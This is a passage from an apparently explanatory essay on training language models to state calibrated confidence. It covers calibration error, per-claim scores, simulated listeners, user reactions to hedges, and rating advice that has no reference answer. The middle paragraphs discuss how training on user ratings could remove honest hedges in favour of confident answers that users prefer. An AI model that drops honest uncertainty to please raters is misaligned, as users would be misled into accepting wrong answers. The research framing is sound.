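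The method still left a large calibration error (0.21) on unfamiliar questions, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers. Its responses were more than twice as long (249 tokens against 92), mostly because it wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. Without that analysis, the trained model used 113 tokens and had a calibration error of 0.09.

### From a confidence score to wording that users accept

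A single confidence score suits a short answer better than a long one. For an answer with five claims, "I'm 50% sure" might be honest, but the reader wouldn't know which claim to check. A long answer needs a confidence score for each claim, and training those scores with a Brier penalty would require someone to check every claim.

The score must also be put into words that people interpret correctly. Damani and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues that adds a simulated listener to training. The listener infers the speaker's confidence from its wording, and the speaker's reward depends on that inference. However, a simulated listener may not interpret a hedge as a person would.

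It is unclear whether users would be satisfied with the result. Irons and colleagues cite research in which first-person hedges reduced trust in an AI but made its users more accurate. That is good for users, but a developer looking at trust ratings might see it as a failure. Most participants in Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' study preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance, which suggests that some users would resist. But Gaertig and Simmons found that people accepted numerical probabilities from human advisers.

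Damani's team did not test its model on users. A useful experiment would give people the same answers with or without calibrated hedges, then measure their satisfaction and how many wrong answers they accept. If the hedges lowered satisfaction, later training on users' ratings could remove the hedges that the calibration reward produced.

### Questions with no checkable answer

Suppose the customer asks whether she should accept store credit instead of a refund. No record contains the right answer, and comparing responses with a reference answer could penalise good advice that differs from it. But *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that AI ratings made without a reference changed between runs and bunched near the top of the scale.

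An expert can still check parts of the advice against the shop's records, including whether the credit expires and whether the customer can change her mind, even though nobody can mark the recommendation itself right or wrong. A separate rater can judge whether the reply makes a recommendation at all.

For the recommendation itself, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing whether raters give the same verdict later or when the question is reworded. Inconsistent verdicts are weak evidence of a real preference. But a rater who always favours a confident tone would pass this test, so consistency doesn't prove that the advice is good. A developer can check for this bias by showing raters confident and cautious versions of the same advice. If the ratings differ, tone is affecting them. This check works even when nobody knows which recommendation is best.

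The customer's judgment in hindsight can also help, but it is harder to interpret here than in the shopping experiment. She might be glad she took the credit because the shop later held a sale, or regret it because the shop closed. Neither event would show whether the advice was sensible when she received it. A developer would need outcomes from many similar customers, including some who received different advice.
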